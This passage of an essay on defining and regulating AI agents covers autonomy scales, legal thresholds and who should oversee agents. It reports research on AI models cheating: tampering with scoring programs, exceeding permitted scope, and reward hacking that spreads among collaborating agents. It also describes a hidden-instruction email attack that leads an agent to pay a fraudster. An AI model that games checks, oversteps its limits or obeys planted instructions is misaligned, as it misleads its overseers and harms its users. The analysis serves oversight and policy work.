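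Given their scores, the two versions seem to need different oversight. The owner can check the first from time to time by comparing a few summaries with the emails. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend continuous monitoring and a way to override highly autonomous systems, which would apply to the second version if it pays bills without approval. Limiting the size of each payment and requiring the owner to approve any new payee would also help.

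The language model may be the same in both versions. If a fraudster sends an email containing hidden instructions, the first version may write a misleading summary, while the second may send the fraudster money. An overseer who asked only whether the *model* was an agent would miss this difference.

Grading by autonomy alone can rank the two versions in the wrong order of risk. The first is highly autonomous in Feng and colleagues' sense because it runs every morning without involving its owner. If the second asks before every payment, it is less autonomous but can do more harm. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their autonomy levels and states that higher autonomy calls for stricter controls. That rule is reasonable for programs with the same access, but these two have different access.

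### Cheating rates among systems with the same label

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, includes a measure of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks when acting as agents. Most current definitions would count all of these systems as agents. Each model attempts 25 scenarios several times, and its score is the average share of runs in which it cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the task, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

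OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. If these rates held in ordinary use, a firm that ran 1,000 tasks a day would have about 8 cases of cheating a day with the first model and 628 with the second. Calling both models agents would not help the firm choose between them.

The results don't show that the label is useless, however. Gray Swan tested only agents, so its comparison can't show whether agents cheat more than other systems. Some makes of car crash far more often than others, but it still makes sense to require a licence to drive any of them. A chatbot without tools can't delete another team's files, so the label at least helps identify which systems need this kind of test.

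A high percentage in Gray Swan's results doesn't mean that a model is more of an agent. A model that tampers with the scoring program may be pursuing a high score very effectively, or it may have picked up a habit in training that has little to do with the task. The percentages don't distinguish between these explanations.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't reliably rank models with similar scores. The ranking also depends on what Gray Swan measures. Google's newest models cheated more often than the leaders but were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

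The UK's AI Security Institute has measured cheating too, in tests of cyber skills. It counts a model as cheating if the model exceeds the task's permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It treats its results as minimum estimates because an automated monitor may miss some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that four of the models each cheated in 9.1% to 14.1% of 475 runs. That range is much narrower than Gray Swan's, but the two organisations tested different models on different tasks. An overseer would learn more from testing a system on the work it will do.

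Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes tasks. Gray Swan's percentages come from ordinary tasks, so they can't confirm this by themselves. The view has some support from research that Anthropic published in August 2026 and Faisal summarises, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

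### The case for a sharp legal line

Profiles and percentages can work poorly in law, even if they may suit an engineer. People need to be able to tell in advance whether a law applies to them, and regulators need to be able to prove that somebody has broken it. Suppose a law required extra monitoring for any system with "significant goal-directedness". A small firm might not know whether its email program qualified, and a regulator would have to prove that the program was goal-directed enough before it could impose a fine.

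Companies can also game graded tests. Feng and colleagues propose to measure a system's autonomy by first running it on a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it gets the highest autonomy level. If not, a user gives it more help each round until it succeeds often enough. A developer that wanted lighter rules could submit a version that performs badly without help. The method also doesn't fully separate autonomy from ability, because a system designed to work alone would get a lower level if it weren't very good at it.

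Vague language may also let a firm tell a regulator that it only sells a software tool, then tell an injured customer that the agent acted unexpectedly. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains that tort law, which covers compensation for harm, traditionally relies on a clear causal link between somebody's intentions and the harm. AI agents can produce results nobody intended or foresaw.

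The article also describes Christina Lee's work on "shadow principals", her term for developers who keep a hidden influence over agents that are supposed to serve their users. For example, a developer could secretly instruct a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. Lee argues that such developers fall outside existing categories of agency law, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them.

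Chan and colleagues would say that people remain responsible in all these cases, much as an employer who hires negligently can be liable when an employee causes harm. To apply that principle, a court also needs a rule that identifies which people are responsible and for what.

### Choosing a line without discovering one

These are good reasons to have clear legal lines, but legislators can draw a clear line without finding a natural boundary between agents and other systems. A speed limit of 50 km/h works because drivers know what it is and the police can measure their speed, even though driving at 51 is not different in kind from driving at 50.

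The AI AGENT Act, a bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would make oversight depend on whether a program is an agent. According to The Regulatory Review, it would cover consumer programs in which an AI model plans autonomously and carries out tasks with tools, but not programs that only answer one prompt at a time. Users would have to give the covered programs documented, revocable authorisation that limits what the programs may do, and the programs would have to keep records of their actions. The bill's supporters don't need to claim that its definition captures what agency really is, though lawyers could still argue over whether a program plans "autonomously".

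A rule based on what a program is allowed to do would be easier to check. For example, a law could cover any program that can make payments without a person's approval. A firm could tell from the program's permissions whether the law applied, and could not avoid it by calling the program a workflow.

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, propose distinguishing between tasks, with a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks according to their risk and a law listing the legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. Under such rules, the email program might file messages freely, need approval to pay a bill and have no power to take out a loan. If the law said that a *person* had to agree to the loan, a court would not need to decide whether the program was an agent.

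Some changes to liability law wouldn't require classifying a system as an agent either. Maarten Herbosch, whose work The Regulatory Review also summarises, proposes treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect.

Scales can also be used to draw legal lines. The standard levels of driving automation depend on fairly definite conditions, such as whether a person must be ready to take control. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites them as an example of a scale that can support regulation. But a law would have to state the conditions rather than just name a level, because different scales use the same names for different levels, as the comparison in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows.

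Firms can also get around thresholds that legislators choose. If payments under €100 need no approval, a program can split a larger bill into several payments. A firm could avoid the AI Agent Index's threshold of three tool calls by combining three tools into one. Legislators can close such gaps, but only if they keep the threshold's purpose in mind. The two questions from the tool view help identify that purpose. The payment rule is meant to limit what a program can affect, so regulators should add up payments toward the same bill.

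Feng and colleagues suggest a way to keep a legal line up to date. An independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which a system may operate with a particular model and set of tools in a particular environment. If the developer added a tool that could change a database, the certificate would no longer be valid, so the email program would need a new one before it could start paying bills.

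They also warn against relying on whether a system can complete a dangerous task by itself. Suppose one system can earn money on its own, while another needs only a user's approval to do the same. If the user can approve with a click, the two pose similar risks, but a pass-or-fail test would treat them very differently.

### The program, its training, the group or the organisation

Legislators also have to decide what people should oversee. The most obvious option is the program itself, because its owner can log its actions and restrict its permissions, though inspecting the finished program may not reveal why it behaves as it does.

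A training process can be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal test even if the program it produces is not, so an overseer who examined only the program could miss the source of its apparent goals. There is also a more practical reason to oversee training. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the AI Security Institute found that cheating depends substantially on the techniques used to train a model, not just on its abilities. NIST similarly advises developers to design training tasks carefully so that models don't learn to earn rewards in unintended ways.

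This applies even to systems that few people would call agents. Chan and colleagues cite research in which simple prediction programs, depending on how they were trained, could get better results by changing users' interests instead of predicting them more accurately.

When several agents work together, the group also needs oversight. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models to test whether cheating spreads between agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

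The effect carried over to new tasks. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A firm that tested each of these agents alone would have badly underestimated how often they would cheat together. Vaid's results also suggest that rejecting a cheat isn't enough if other agents can still see it, so an overseer may need to remove it from the shared record. The risk also exists outside experiments. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

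*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives other reasons to examine the whole group. Agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input, and may reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. One agent's mistake can also spread to others. For example, if a personnel agent records the wrong start date for a new employee, the agents that set up computer access and pay may both use it.

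Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents and other systems. That is a sensible place to watch how agents interact, but overseers should also check who approves the agents' actions. Feng and colleagues count an AI system as a user if it asks an agent to do something. A group of agents could therefore operate at the "approver" level without a person approving their actions.

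The organisation that deploys the agents can usually control these arrangements. Reid and colleagues advise organisations that decide how all their agents are set up. These organisations can separate agents, limit their permissions or switch them off. They can also pay a fine, which a program cannot. Placing legal duties on the organisation also makes it harder to blame "the agent".

But the deploying organisation often can't oversee training, because it buys its models from another company. An employer that uses the email program can limit the program's payments but probably can't retrain the model. The developer can retrain it but may not know that the employer has connected it to a bank account. Each needs information that only the other has, so a law that made just one of them responsible would leave part of the risk unsupervised.
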